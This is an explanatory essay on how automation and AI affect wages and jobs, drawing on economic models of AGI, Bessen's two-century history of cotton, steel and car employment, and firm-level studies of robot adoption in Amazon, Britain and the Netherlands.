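For example, a country might produce $100 billion a year, of which workers receive 60 per cent. Automation raises GDP by 12 per cent and lowers the labour share to 55 per cent. The wage bill rises from $60 billion to $61.6 billion, an increase of less than 3 per cent. If a so-so technology lowered the labour share by the same amount but raised GDP by only 2 per cent, the wage bill would fall to $56.1 billion. How much of any gain in the wage bill comes as jobs rather than pay depends partly on how many more people want to work when pay rises.

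After the first rise in GDP, people invest in more capital because automation has made it more profitable, and the extra machines raise demand for the tasks that only people can do. Improvements to machines already in use have the same effect. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, a summary of the same theory, describes these effects as only partly offsetting the loss of tasks.

Economists also disagree about how worrying a falling labour share is. The hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If the share falls from 60 to 59 per cent, the wage still rises as long as output per hour grows by more than 1.7 per cent. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that a lower labour share would raise the average wage in all twelve countries they studied. They fitted a standard production function, a formula linking output to capital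 and labour, to national data for the United States from 1954 to 2019, and for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the share would raise wages by 2.4 per cent.

This estimate assumes competitive markets, and Autor and Kausik accept that wages would fall if firms had lowered the labour share by using market power. Another problem is that the result depends on the units used for capital. Their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars. If they used thousands of dollars and kept the same coefficients, the formula would show US wages falling with the labour share. Whether automation can raise wages while lowering the labour share does not depend on this estimate, but the size of the effect does.

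*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, which treats AI as a separate kind of capital, similarly finds that better AI raises wages in its model unless firms can replace workers with AI far more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come mostly from older machinery.

### New tasks

The labour share would fall towards zero if firms only automated. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, it can stay stable because people also invent new tasks in which they do better than machines. These tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour, which is called the reinstatement effect. In the nineteenth century, the new work included that of engineers, machinists, railway conductors and managers. More recently, it has included programming and computer security.

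Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between man and machine*, describe a mechanism that could keep automation and the invention of new tasks for people in balance. When automation raises productivity more than wages, workers become cheaper relative to what they produce, so inventing new tasks for them becomes more profitable. They add that this incentive may not be strong enough to make up for automation. They estimate that displacement of workers by automation and reinstatement through new tasks were about equal in the United States for four decades after the Second World War, but that reinstatement has been weaker since.

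New tasks can also take a long time to appear. While machines were replacing farm workers in the United States, the labour share within industry rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890, which Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to new kinds of factory work. That rise took 40 years, most of a working life. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. The new tasks may not have caused that growth, since an occupation growing for other reasons may also take on new tasks.

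Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new jobs offer lasting protection. They break work into very small steps and argue that a new job only combines old steps in a new way. Writing instructions for AI systems is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before. If machines can already do every step in a new job, they can do the job as soon as it exists.

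### When machines can do nearly everything

Korinek and Suh study what would happen to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. Like most models of this kind, theirs assumes that everyone who wants a job finds one at some wage, so it cannot predict unemployment, and the damage from automation appears as lower pay. In a real economy, some people would stop working if the wage fell below the legal minimum or below what they were willing to accept.

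In the model, producing anything takes many different tasks, and doing more of one cannot easily make up for doing less of another. Some tasks are too complex for machines. In the rest, one unit of capital does as much work as one person. The table applies the model's formulas with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. It shows wages and output as multiples of their levels without automation.

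| Tasks that machines can do | Wage with 1 machine per worker | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Output with 10 machines per worker | Labour share with 10 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 91% |
| 70% | 1.0 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 65% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 38% |
| 91% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9% |

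At first automation raises wages. People move to the tasks that machines cannot do, and because those tasks were holding back production, each worker becomes more valuable. With ten machines per worker, the wage rises to nearly five times its starting level while the labour share falls from 100 to 65 per cent. After that, too many workers compete for too few tasks, and the wage falls. Once machines can do about 91 per cent of tasks, the remaining tasks no longer provide enough work for everybody. Some people must then do the same work as machines, and all workers are paid only what it costs to use a machine.

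The table also shows how much wages depend on investment. When machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, the wage is 1.0 with one machine per worker and 3.7 with ten. Automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, and Korinek and Suh describe wages as the result of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If the stock of machines could adjust instantly, wages would keep rising until machines could do every task, and would then collapse.

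In their simulations, output and wages rise forever at about the pace of the past century if some tasks always remain too complex for machines and automation proceeds steadily. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows about ten times faster but wages collapse. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large part of all work but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then recover once enough capital has accumulated.

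Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the period after AGI arrives, when computing capacity keeps growing without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if it must expand for the economy to keep growing, as with producing energy and food. Other work, such as the arts or hospitality, is supplementary. In his model, machines eventually take over all the bottlenecks, though people may work on them too, and some supplementary work may stay with people.

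Wages in this economy do not fall to zero, because computing capacity is scarce and has other uses. If the computers needed to do an hour of a nurse's work could instead produce goods worth $40, a nurse earns up to $40 an hour. But that limit stays at $40 while the economy grows, so the labour share falls towards zero. When Restrepo extends the model to AI systems that do scientific research, his formula for output implies that wages grow with technology, although the labour share still falls towards zero. Korinek and Suh also find that automated research raises wages.

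Restrepo shows that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. Workers could always set up a separate zone without AI, produce as people did before and earn the old wages, so in a competitive economy workers as a whole cannot earn less. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages because Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing capacity at all. In the table, the wage also never falls below its level without automation, but it can still lose nearly four-fifths of its peak value. Restrepo's result therefore does not guarantee that wages will stay at the level people earn in an already partly automated economy, or that no individual will lose, since some can lose while the total rises.

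The proof also assumes that only labour and computing capacity are scarce. If producers in the zone without AI need land or energy, they have to bid for them against the AI economy, and wages can then fall below their old level. This is much the same problem as Ricardo's horses, which ate the food that had supported the farm's workers. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh are less optimistic. When they add a fixed resource such as minerals to their model, growth eventually stops and wages collapse.

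Much also depends on whether machines can do every essential task. In Korinek and Suh's model, if 1 per cent of tasks stayed out of reach and the number of machines grew without limit, the wage would approach 10,000 times its starting level. No economy would get that far, because people would stop building machines that earned almost nothing. If machines could do that last 1 per cent as well, the wage would fall back to its starting level. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes the same point with a different formula. If buyers always spend 30 per cent of their money on physical work and only people can do an essential part of it, workers receive 30 per cent of national income however much computing capacity grows. Restrepo assumes instead that, with enough computing capacity, machines can do any physical work.

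*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI systems' work will remain the bottleneck. Firms that run more AI systems than people can supervise will produce work that looks useful but is not, so people will still be needed to give directions, verify results and take legal responsibility. This argument holds only if AI systems cannot learn to check one another's work reliably.

People may also help automate the tasks they still do. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), doing a task produces data that make machines better at that task and at others. When tasks cannot easily stand in for one another, the economy approaches full automation and wages stop growing in the long run. So a task that others depend on raises wages as long as only people can do it, but its high value is also a strong reason to automate it.

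Society could decide to keep some work for people even when machines can do it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible. They also find that slowing automation would raise wages considerably, but the country would give up a growing part of the output it could have had.

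## Two centuries of jobs in cotton, steel and cars

The theory of jobs within an industry depends heavily on how buyers respond to lower prices. In the longest historical test of the theory, *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) collected figures on output, prices and production workers in three American industries: cotton textiles from the early nineteenth century, steel from 1860 and motor vehicles from 1910. In all three, output per hour and the workforce both grew for generations. Later, the workforce shrank while output per hour kept growing.

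### The record

Bessen measured output in physical units: yards of cloth (including synthetic fibres from 1930), tons of raw steel, and the number of cars and trucks. He chose physical units because price indexes become unreliable over such long periods, but these units ignore quality. A car made in 2007 counts the same as one made in 1910, so the figures understate how much car workers' productivity grew.

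His job counts for cotton and steel before 1958 come largely from Lebergott's *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* (1966), which estimated the number of wage earners for each census year. The peak years in the table are therefore accurate only to within a decade.

| | Growth in output per hour | Workers at the start | Workers at the peak | Workers in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.9% a year, 1820–1995 | 12,000 (1820) | 450,000 (1920) | 16,000 |
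| Steel | 2.4% a year, 1860–1982 | 43,000 (1860) | 550,000 (1950) | 100,000 |

Output per hour in cotton and steel grew by about 3 per cent a year in the nineteenth century, when both industries were hiring, and at similar rates in the late twentieth, when they were shedding workers. Faster productivity growth therefore did not cause the fall in employment.

In motor vehicles, output per hour grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1910 and 2007, and jobs peaked much later than in cotton and steel. US makers of vehicles, bodies and parts had 1.31 million employees in 2000, according to *Full-time and part-time employees*, a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's public database. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automotive Industry* page gives 965,500 for October 2026, about a quarter lower. Both counts include office staff and production workers.

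Jobs in vehicle assembly plants fell from 316,500 in 1987 to 146,900 in 2009, then rose to 298,400 in 2024, according to FRED's *Employment for Manufacturing*. Assembly is also a shrinking part of the industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Shifts in auto industry employment, 1979-98* (1999) shows that assembly lost 121,200 jobs over those years while parts makers gained 105,700. Assembly plants lost a quarter of their jobs, but the loss across assembly, parts and stamping plants together was about 2 per cent.

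### Why demand becomes saturated

Bessen's explanation is that people run short of new uses for a product. He takes the idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that if stone became cheaper, existing customers would save money and other people would start using it in place of brick or to pave roads. Buyers pay for every use that is worth more to them than the price.

Suppose a product has 100 possible uses, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10, and that labour is its only cost. At $9, people buy 10 units. An 11 per cent cut to $8 doubles sales, so the industry needs far more labour. At $2, people already buy 80 units. Halving the price to $1 adds only 10 more, so the industry needs far less labour. The elasticity of demand is well above 1 at the higher prices and well below 1 at the lower prices.

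Most cotton went into clothes. Bessen writes that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing, because cloth was expensive and much of it was made slowly at home. As cloth became cheaper, people could buy a second set and a third. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had enough clothes, and further price cuts mainly increased sales of curtains and upholstery.

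To fit this idea to the data, Bessen assumes that the values of different uses follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of very valuable uses. Consumption per head is then:

consumption per head = γ × [1 − Φ((−ln A − μ) ÷ σ)]

Here A is output per hour, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is the most that people would consume if the product were almost free, and μ and σ describe the middle and the spread of the values. Output per hour can stand in for the price because in the model the price equals the wage divided by output per hour. When A rises, cloth becomes cheaper relative to wages, whether because its price falls or because pay rises.

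For cotton, Bessen estimates that γ is 133 yards a year, μ is −1.74 and σ is 1.29. The table applies these estimates to a mill industry whose output per hour quadruples with each row, which takes about 47 years at 3 per cent growth a year.

| Yards per hour of work | Yards bought per head each year | Elasticity of demand | Hours of mill work per head each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
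| 1 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 52 | 0.76 | 13.0 |
| 16 | 105 | 0.28 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 129 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

The first row roughly matches 1810, when Bessen puts the elasticity at 2.13. The first quadrupling of output per hour nearly triples the labor needed to make each American's cloth, while the last cuts it by more than two-thirds. The labor needed peaks at about 2.3 yards an hour, when the elasticity falls to 1, the threshold from the simple theory.

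On this curve, cotton should have reached its turning point in the 1880s, but the number of mill workers went on rising until about 1920, mainly because the US population grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1860 and 1920. If output per hour grows by 3 per cent a year and the population by 2 per cent, total hours of work keep rising until the elasticity falls to about a third. The working week also became shorter, so mills needed more people for the same total hours.

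Dividing Lebergott's job counts by the census population gives about 1.2 cotton mill workers per 1,000 Americans in 1820, 3.9 in 1860, 4.2 in 1920 and 1.7 in 1960. Highly elastic demand can explain the tripling before 1860. After that, mill jobs grew mostly because there were more Americans to clothe. Bessen includes population in his predictions, but population growth is part of the reason employment climbs for so long in his charts. The climb would be shorter for an industry in a country with a stable population.

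Bessen estimates that elasticities also fell in the other two industries, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Buyers differed much less in how they valued cars than in how they valued cloth, with a spread (σ) of 0.49 against 1.29, so many people became able to buy cars at about the same time after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913. Employment grew faster in cars than in cotton even though output per hour grew more slowly.

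Faster productivity growth speeds up both the rise and the later fall in employment. If output per hour in cotton had grown by 6 per cent a year instead of 3, hours of mill work per head would have risen twice as fast and peaked after less than 40 years instead of about 75. Demand that is elastic today may not stay elastic for long, which is one reason why Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, limits his conclusions about new technology to the next 10 or 20 years.

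### How much the fit proves

The curves account for 98 to 99 per cent of the variation in consumption per head in each industry, using output per hour as the only explanatory variable. This close fit is limited evidence for the curves, because both quantities rose for most of a century or more, and almost any curve that climbs and then levels off would fit them well. A simple quadratic that Bessen tried first also accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in cotton and steel and 90 per cent in cars.

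The quadratic supports his main point about demand. If the elasticity had been constant, the squared term would have been about zero. It was clearly negative in all three industries, which means that consumption responded less and less to each further gain in output per hour. The lognormal curve could not have shown this on its own, because it has a built-in maximum, so the elasticity must eventually fall towards zero and the data determine only when.

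The match between predicted and actual employment adds little further support. Bessen predicts jobs by multiplying predicted consumption per head by population, adjusting for imports, and dividing by actual output per worker, which is itself calculated from actual employment. If the consumption figure were exactly right, the formula would have to return the true number of jobs, so the accuracy of the job prediction depends on the demand curve used to predict consumption.

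Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a boom in demand can change output per hour, for example if firms bring old equipment back into use. Bessen checked for this by replacing measured productivity with the calendar year, which a boom cannot affect. His predictions barely changed for cotton and steel, and changed more for cars. But incomes, cities and railways also grew steadily over time, so this check cannot rule out that they drove demand.

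Bessen reports in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* that the historian Robert Zevin traced the surge in demand for cotton cloth after 1815, which reached 8 or 9 per cent a year, mainly to the growing population of the West. Zevin also credited rising incomes, urbanisation, cheaper transport and the high price of substitutes. Bessen does not dispute these causes, and Zevin's guess at the early elasticity of demand, about 2.5, is close to his. But if cheaper transport brought cloth to new customers, some of the growth in demand that seems due to the power loom was due to canals and roads.

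Bessen's best argument that prices mattered more than incomes for cloth demand is the size of the changes. Between 1810 and 2011 American income per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and prices fell by a similar proportion. The turning point is also hard to explain by rising incomes alone, because such an account would need a reason why cloth behaved like a luxury in the nineteenth century and a necessity in the twentieth.

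The choice of industries is a bigger weakness. Cotton, steel and cars were "leading industries", which Bessen acknowledges were by definition the fast-growing ones. An industry that mechanised early and lost workers from the start would not be among them. The three cases show that an industry can raise output per hour by 2 or 3 per cent a year and still add workers for a century, but not how often this happens.

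### Imports and changing tastes

Imports, as well as saturated demand, may have contributed to the later job losses. Americans began to buy more goods from abroad, which affected cotton and steel mainly through products made from them. US imports of cloth and steel were modest, at 8.9 per cent of domestic production for textiles in 2005 and 5.2 per cent for steel. But these figures leave out the foreign cloth in imported shirts and the foreign steel in imported machines.

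Bessen stops fitting his curves at 1995 for cotton and 1982 for steel because his measure of consumption drops sharply after those years. He then extends the curves to 2011 to estimate how many jobs would have been lost without growing imports or other changes.

| | Jobs lost | Loss predicted from productivity and demand | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton and synthetic textiles, 1950–2011 | 334,000 | 238,000 | 71% |
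| Steel, 1950–2011 | 450,000 | 361,000 | 80% |
| Cotton and synthetic textiles, 1995–2011 | 104,000 | 36,000 | 35% |

The long-run shares don't show a change that came in the 1990s. From 1950 to 1995 the curve accounts for 202,000 of the 230,000 textile jobs lost, or 88 per cent. After that, most of the loss had causes outside the model, chiefly the collapse of American clothing manufacture under foreign competition. In 2011 mills had about 16,000 production workers, compared with the 98,000 the curve predicts.

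The remainder also includes everything else the model omits, including the recession after 2008 and changes in taste. Bessen notes that aluminium and other materials may have replaced some steel in cars and cans from the 1970s. Lebergott attributed the fall in cotton jobs between 1930 and 1950 to competition from new producing countries and new fibres, and did not mention that people might already have had enough clothes. Bessen's figures already include the new fibres, so those fibres cannot explain the decline in his series, but foreign competition could have started earlier than his split implies.

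His model also assumes that machines make workers faster and never take over tasks entirely. If power looms and steel furnaces did take over tasks, the elasticity needed to keep jobs growing was higher than 1, and employment could have turned down before demand was saturated. A rival account puts more weight on the balance between automation and new tasks for people, and draws on evidence from whole economies.

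### Other industries and countries

Employment has also risen and then fallen in other industries and countries. Bessen cites research by Francisco Buera, Joseph Kaboski and Dani Rodrik that finds this pattern in manufacturing across rich and developing countries. It also appears in British cotton mills, where Lebergott puts employment at about 580,000 around 1910 and, on a different count, 322,000 around 1950. Blien and colleagues find low demand elasticities for industries in nine rich countries since 1970, which fits the falling phase of the pattern.

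A rise and fall in an industry's employment does not by itself show the cause. Lebergott's figures for American railways rise from 7,000 workers in 1840 to 2.2 million in 1920 and fall to 883,000 in 1960. He attributes much of the decline between 1930 and 1950 to government subsidies for other kinds of transport, so the fall in railway jobs is not good evidence that Americans' demand for travel had been met. Farm employment also rose, from 3.6 million workers in 1840 to a peak of 11.8 million in 1910, then fell to 6 million in 1960. Lebergott attributes most of the growth to population and the settlement of new land at first, and later to exports.

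Bessen tested this more directly with computers. If manufacturing has reached the saturated stage and most services have not, computers should reduce jobs in manufacturing and add them elsewhere. He compared 227 US industries between 1984 and 2007, using government survey data on whether people used a computer at work. In his basic estimate, average computer use was associated with about 3 per cent fewer hours of work each year in manufacturing and about 1 per cent more in other industries, though the second figure was not statistically significant.

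Bessen's results depend on the method. When he allowed for permanent differences between industries, computer use was associated with job losses both inside and outside manufacturing, though the losses were larger in manufacturing. In another version, he predicted computer use from the share of sedentary jobs in each industry before computers spread. The job gain outside manufacturing then grew to 2.5 per cent a year, but the loss in manufacturing disappeared. The test gives some support to the idea that demand matters, but Bessen inferred demand from the history of manufacturing as a whole and did not measure it in any of the 227 industries.

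### What would have happened without the machines

Figures for the whole industry are not distorted when American mills take business from one another, as studies of single firms can be. A century is also long enough for prices to fall, people to find new uses for cloth, and firms to open and close.

The same figures do not show how many people would have worked in cotton if the power loom had not arrived in 1814. Americans might have bought British cloth or kept weaving at home. In 1820 households made about 9.6 million yards of cotton cloth, which Bessen estimates took the equivalent of 5,600 full-time workers, nearly half as many as the mills employed. By 1830 home production had almost vanished, so some of the first mill jobs replaced unpaid work at home.

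The decline is just as hard to interpret. Bessen's curve implies that American steelworks would have kept most of their workers if output per hour had stopped rising in 1950, since each ton would still have needed as much labour. But foreign steelmakers would have kept improving, and American plants with 1950 costs would probably have lost customers to them. Productivity growth may therefore have caused most of the job losses while also preserving many of the 100,000 jobs that remained.

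Growth in one industry can also shrink another. American output of horse-drawn carriages, buggies and sulkies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921, and output of farm wagons and other horse-drawn commercial vehicles fell almost as steeply. The number of car workers rose as people switched to cars and trucks, but that figure does not subtract the jobs lost in making carriages and wagons.

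## What happens to jobs at firms that automate

Amazon had well over a million robots in its warehouses in November 2026 and roughly as many operations staff, according to *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026). Its total workforce was about 1,576,000 at the end of 2025, according to its annual report. Work per package has fallen sharply. The number of packages shipped per employee each year rose from 175 to nearly 3,870 in a decade, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited by GeekWire. The average site had 670 employees in 2024, down from just under 1,000 in 2020, according to Heise's *Amazon "employs" over one million robots*.

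Some of that change probably has little to do with robots. Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model* reports that Amazon's own delivery service processed 5.9 billion orders in 2023. Dividing this by 1.5 million employees gives about 3,900, so the Journal's figure seems to count only parcels that Amazon delivers itself. Couriers and post offices used to deliver far more of Amazon's parcels, and the count rose as Amazon took over their work. Staff per site would also fall if Amazon opened more small sites.

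Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon's robotics division, says that robots need not reduce jobs. Fortune (2025) asked him whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer as robots spread. He said it could have 1,000 or more, because robots let a site process more orders, and more orders bring more problems that people have to fix. But *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* (New York Times, October 2025) reported from internal documents that executives expected to sell twice as many products by 2033 and hoped robots would let the company avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the US.

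These accounts are compatible. Amazon had almost 1.2 million US employees at the time. The plan implies that Amazon would need about 1.8 million to sell twice as much without more robots, and about 1.2 million with them. Nobody would lose a job, but Amazon would employ 600,000 fewer people than it would without the additional robots.

Even that figure assumes that sales would double with or without the robots, so it doesn't measure how many jobs the robots eliminate. The robots would save about 30 cents an item, according to the documents reported by Robotics and Automation News (2025). If they help sales grow by allowing lower prices and faster delivery, Amazon would sell less and hire fewer people without them. Some of its new customers would also have shopped elsewhere, so other retailers will need fewer staff. Neither effect can be measured from Amazon's records.

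### Comparing firms before and after

To estimate what would have happened without the machines, economists look at similar firms that had not bought any. The usual method is the event study. Baksy, Chandler and Lambert (2025), in *Anatomy of Automation*, applied it to about 27,000 British manufacturing sites between 2005 and 2023. It has four steps:

1. Find the year in which a plant first used the machine. This is the event.
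2. Measure how much the plant's employment changed between the four years before the event and a given year after it.
3. Measure the change over the same years at plants in the same industry that had not yet bought the machine.
4. Subtract the change at the plants without the machine from the change at the plant that bought it.

Suppose a plant averaged 80 workers before it bought a machine and has 88 four years later, a rise of 10 per cent. If similar plants without the machine grew by 4 per cent, the estimated effect is about 6 per cent.

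Researchers repeat this comparison for each year before and after the event. If the two groups of plants are comparable, the difference between them should be close to zero before the event. Older event studies often compared new buyers with plants that had bought machines years earlier. If those plants were still growing because of their machines, the comparison understated the effect of the new purchases. Baksy and colleagues leave earlier buyers out of the comparison.

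The method's main weakness is that growing firms are the ones that invest, so the estimated effect of a machine can include jobs that came from a large new contract. Baksy and colleagues cite evidence that US firms adopting robots or AI were already larger and growing faster than others, and that Dutch firms that automated also grew faster than those that did not.

To try to deal with this problem, they compare plants only within the same industry and year, so a boom in car sales does not count as an effect of machines. They also adjust for each plant's growth in the year before the event. This adjustment makes the two groups look alike just before the event, so the lack of a difference then is weak evidence that they were comparable. When they control only for the year, plants that were about to buy machines were already growing slightly faster.

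Baksy and colleagues also argue that a sudden jump in demand is unlikely to explain their results, because machines take months or years to plan, approve and install. But a firm can also plan an expansion over several years, and buy machines and hire people as part of it. A better check is to compare plants that bought a machine with plants that bought one later, since both groups invest. The job gains were only slightly smaller in this comparison.

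As another test, they assigned the purchases to plants at random 50 times. The average effect was about zero, so the method does not by itself produce job gains. But this test cannot detect the bias from growing firms, because randomly assigned purchases are unrelated to growth.

French studies that try to remove the bias differ even on its direction. After correcting for it, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues found that the apparent job gains became losses, while Aghion and co-authors found larger gains. Baksy and colleagues accept that their design cannot prove cause and effect.

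### First machines and later ones

The British study covers computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools, which cut and drill metal parts, and industrial robots, which mostly move, weld, pack or assemble things. In 2023, 56 per cent of the production sites surveyed used CNC tools, but only 8 per cent used robots. The sites with robots tended to be large and employed 27 per cent of the workers.

Four years after buying their first CNC tool, plants had about 6 per cent more workers than similar plants that had not bought one. Plants that bought their first robot had about 8 per cent more. In both cases, about 5 percentage points of the gain came in the year of purchase.

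Plants that already had CNC tools and bought more gained about 9 per cent over four years, and the gap was still widening at the end. These plants were already growing a little faster before they expanded, so some of the difference probably comes from the kind of plant that keeps investing. Baksy and colleagues suggest the plants also gained because they had learned how to use the machines and got more out of each later purchase.

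The mix of jobs changed only after these later purchases, when the share of production workers among production, engineering and design staff fell by about 8 percentage points. With that fall and a 9 per cent rise in staff, a plant that had 80 production workers and 20 engineers and designers would end up with about 78 production workers and 31 engineers and designers, so none of the added jobs would be in production.

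First purchases had no clear effect on this proportion, although the theory of tasks predicts that it should fall. One reason may be that new users fit the machine into their existing way of working and reorganise later. Another is that firms often buy CNC tools to make different products. Baksy and colleagues cite an earlier study of US valve makers, in which plants that adopted CNC tools set up, ran and inspected jobs faster and moved towards more customised products. Like the Finnish piston maker, such a plant may need more machinists.

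These gains are relative to other plants. According to official statistics cited in the study, UK manufacturing employment fell from 3.12 million in 2005 to 2.58 million in 2023, or about 4 per cent every four years. A gain of 6 per cent may therefore mean that the buyers grew by 2 per cent while other plants shrank by 4 per cent.

The data source also weakens the evidence on timing. It is a telephone survey that a media company runs for advertisers, covering about 80 per cent of manufacturing jobs. Interviewers reach most sites at least once every three years, and Baksy and colleagues carry the last known figures forward in between. Suppose a plant answers the survey in 2012, grows steadily, buys a robot in 2014 and next answers in 2015. The data will show no growth until 2015, when the robot and three years of hiring will appear together. This could account for part of the jump in the year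 of the event and hide growth that came before the purchase.

The robot figures seem to have the same problem. The data contain 51 first robots in 2021, 638 in 2022 and 7 in 2023. Over a third of recorded adoptions fall in 2022, probably because of when the interviews took place rather than a surge in purchases. The estimates for four years after adoption can only use the 1,024 adoptions up to 2019.

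### More output and less labour per unit

The British survey measures employment but not output, so it cannot be used to separate the labour-saving effect from the output-expansion effect, as Dutch records can. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, linked customs data on robot imports to firms' accounts and workers' tax records for 2009 to 2020. Of nearly 47,000 firms in manufacturing, construction, transport and other industrial sectors, 218 adopted robots. The adopters were mostly large and employed 6.8 per cent of the workers.

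Compared with similar firms, firms that automated increased their output, measured as value added, by 14.9 per cent and their hours worked by 4.3 per cent. Output per hour therefore rose by 10 to 11 per cent. Labour's share of value added fell by 4.6 percentage points.

For a firm that would otherwise have had 1,000 full-time workers, the figures work out as follows:

| | Workers |
|---|---|
| Without robots | 1,000 |
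| Labour-saving effect: same output, less labour per unit | −92 |
| Output-expansion effect: 14.9 per cent more output | +135 |
| With robots | 1,043 |

Robots greatly reduced the number of workers firms needed per unit of output, but output grew enough to more than offset this, so employment rose slightly. A researcher who looked only at headcount could conclude that robots barely affect work.

The table assumes that robots caused the whole difference in output. If the adopters would have grown by 5 per cent more than other firms anyway, because their products were selling well, the robots raised output by only about 9 or 10 per cent. The jobs gained from higher output would then almost exactly match the jobs lost to higher output per hour. Whether robots added or removed jobs at these firms therefore depends on a few percentage points of growth that the firms might have had without robots.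 The Dutch estimates allow firms of different size and productivity to follow different trends, which removes some of this growth but probably not all of it.

### Workers whose tasks robots can do

A firm can gain jobs while some of its workers lose out. Acemoglu and colleagues divided workers by how easily robots could do their work, using three definitions. The first covers manual workers with routine tasks, the second covers occupations whose titles name tasks that robots perform, such as welding, painting or assembly, and the third covers people with no more than about ten years of schooling.

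The simplest approach is to compare pay in each group before and after a firm adopted robots, adjusting for age, sex and similar characteristics. But this does not account for which workers end up at which firms. Firms that adopt robots differ from others even before adopting them. Their workers earned €32 an hour on average, compared with €24 elsewhere, and only 19 per cent had little schooling, compared with 36 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also followed the same people over time, so that workers who would earn well anywhere do not inflate the estimated effect of robots on pay.

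| Workers at firms that adopt robots | Change in hourly pay, simple comparison | Change in hourly pay, same people over time |
|---|---|---|
| Routine manual workers | −5.3% | −0.8% |
| All others | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| Workers in replaceable occupations | −5.9% | −1.4% |
| All others | +3.3% | +1.4% |
| Workers with little schooling | −6.7% | −1.3% |
| All others | +5.0% | +1.8% |

Every effect shrinks by more than half when the analysis follows the same people. The remaining pay losses for replaceable workers are too small to be clearly different from zero. Their pay more clearly fell behind that of colleagues in the same firm and year, by 2 to 3 per cent.

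Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns mainly to the people robot-adopting firms already employed. Before they adopted robots, these firms had engineers, technicians and office staff with unusually high earning potential, whose pay was growing faster. Adopting robots did not noticeably change the kind of people the firms hired.

Average pay began to rise in the year before the robots arrived. Acemoglu and colleagues think firms were already reorganising for them, but the early rise could also mean that the firms were doing well for other reasons.

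Total hours at these firms rose by 4.3 per cent, but the hours of people who already worked there fell by about 2 per cent, so the extra work went to new hires. Firm-level totals cannot show this, because a firm that replaces 50 welders with 93 new workers is recorded only as having gained 43 workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues found no clear effect on whether existing workers still had a job. They think strict Dutch dismissal rules may explain this. Their measure also counts people who leave for another employer as employed. Bessen, Goos, Salomons and van den Berge studied Dutch firms in a wider range of industries between 2000 and 2016, measuring automation by what the firms spent on outside automation services. They found that workers became more likely to leave after their employer automated, and that some lost income as a result. Both findings can hold, because a worker can leave a firm,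 lose some weeks of pay and still be employed at the end of the year.

### Jobs taken from rivals

Event studies of firms are poorly suited to detecting business stealing because the comparison group usually includes the automating firm's rivals, so the rivals' losses show up as gains for the automating firm. Controlling for industry growth makes this worse because it ensures that the firm is compared with its rivals.

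To measure the effect of automation on rivals, Acemoglu and colleagues looked at Dutch firms without robots and calculated what share of their industry's sales went to firms with robots. When this share rose by one standard deviation (about 11 percentage points across the workers in their data), hours at the firms without robots fell by 6 per cent and value added fell by 4.4 per cent.

A rough calculation suggests that these losses were larger than the gains at the adopters. A 4.3 per cent gain at firms with 6.8 per cent of the workers adds about 0.3 per cent to total hours. The average worker at the other firms was in an industry where robot adopters had 3.2 per cent of sales. If losses rise in proportion to that share, the other firms lost between 1 and 2 per cent of their hours. The loss would have to be several times smaller for the adopters' gains to outweigh it.

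Dutch industries with many robots may also differ in other ways, so Acemoglu and colleagues used the number of robots in the same industries in South Korea and Taiwan five years earlier to predict competition from robots in the Netherlands. They assumed that Asian factories adopted robots because of what robots could do, not because of conditions in the Netherlands. The method works only if the Asian robots did not affect Dutch firms directly. They say that South Korean and Taiwanese firms do not compete directly with Dutch ones. If they do, South Korean and Taiwanese exporters may have caused some of the lost business that Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to Dutch robots.

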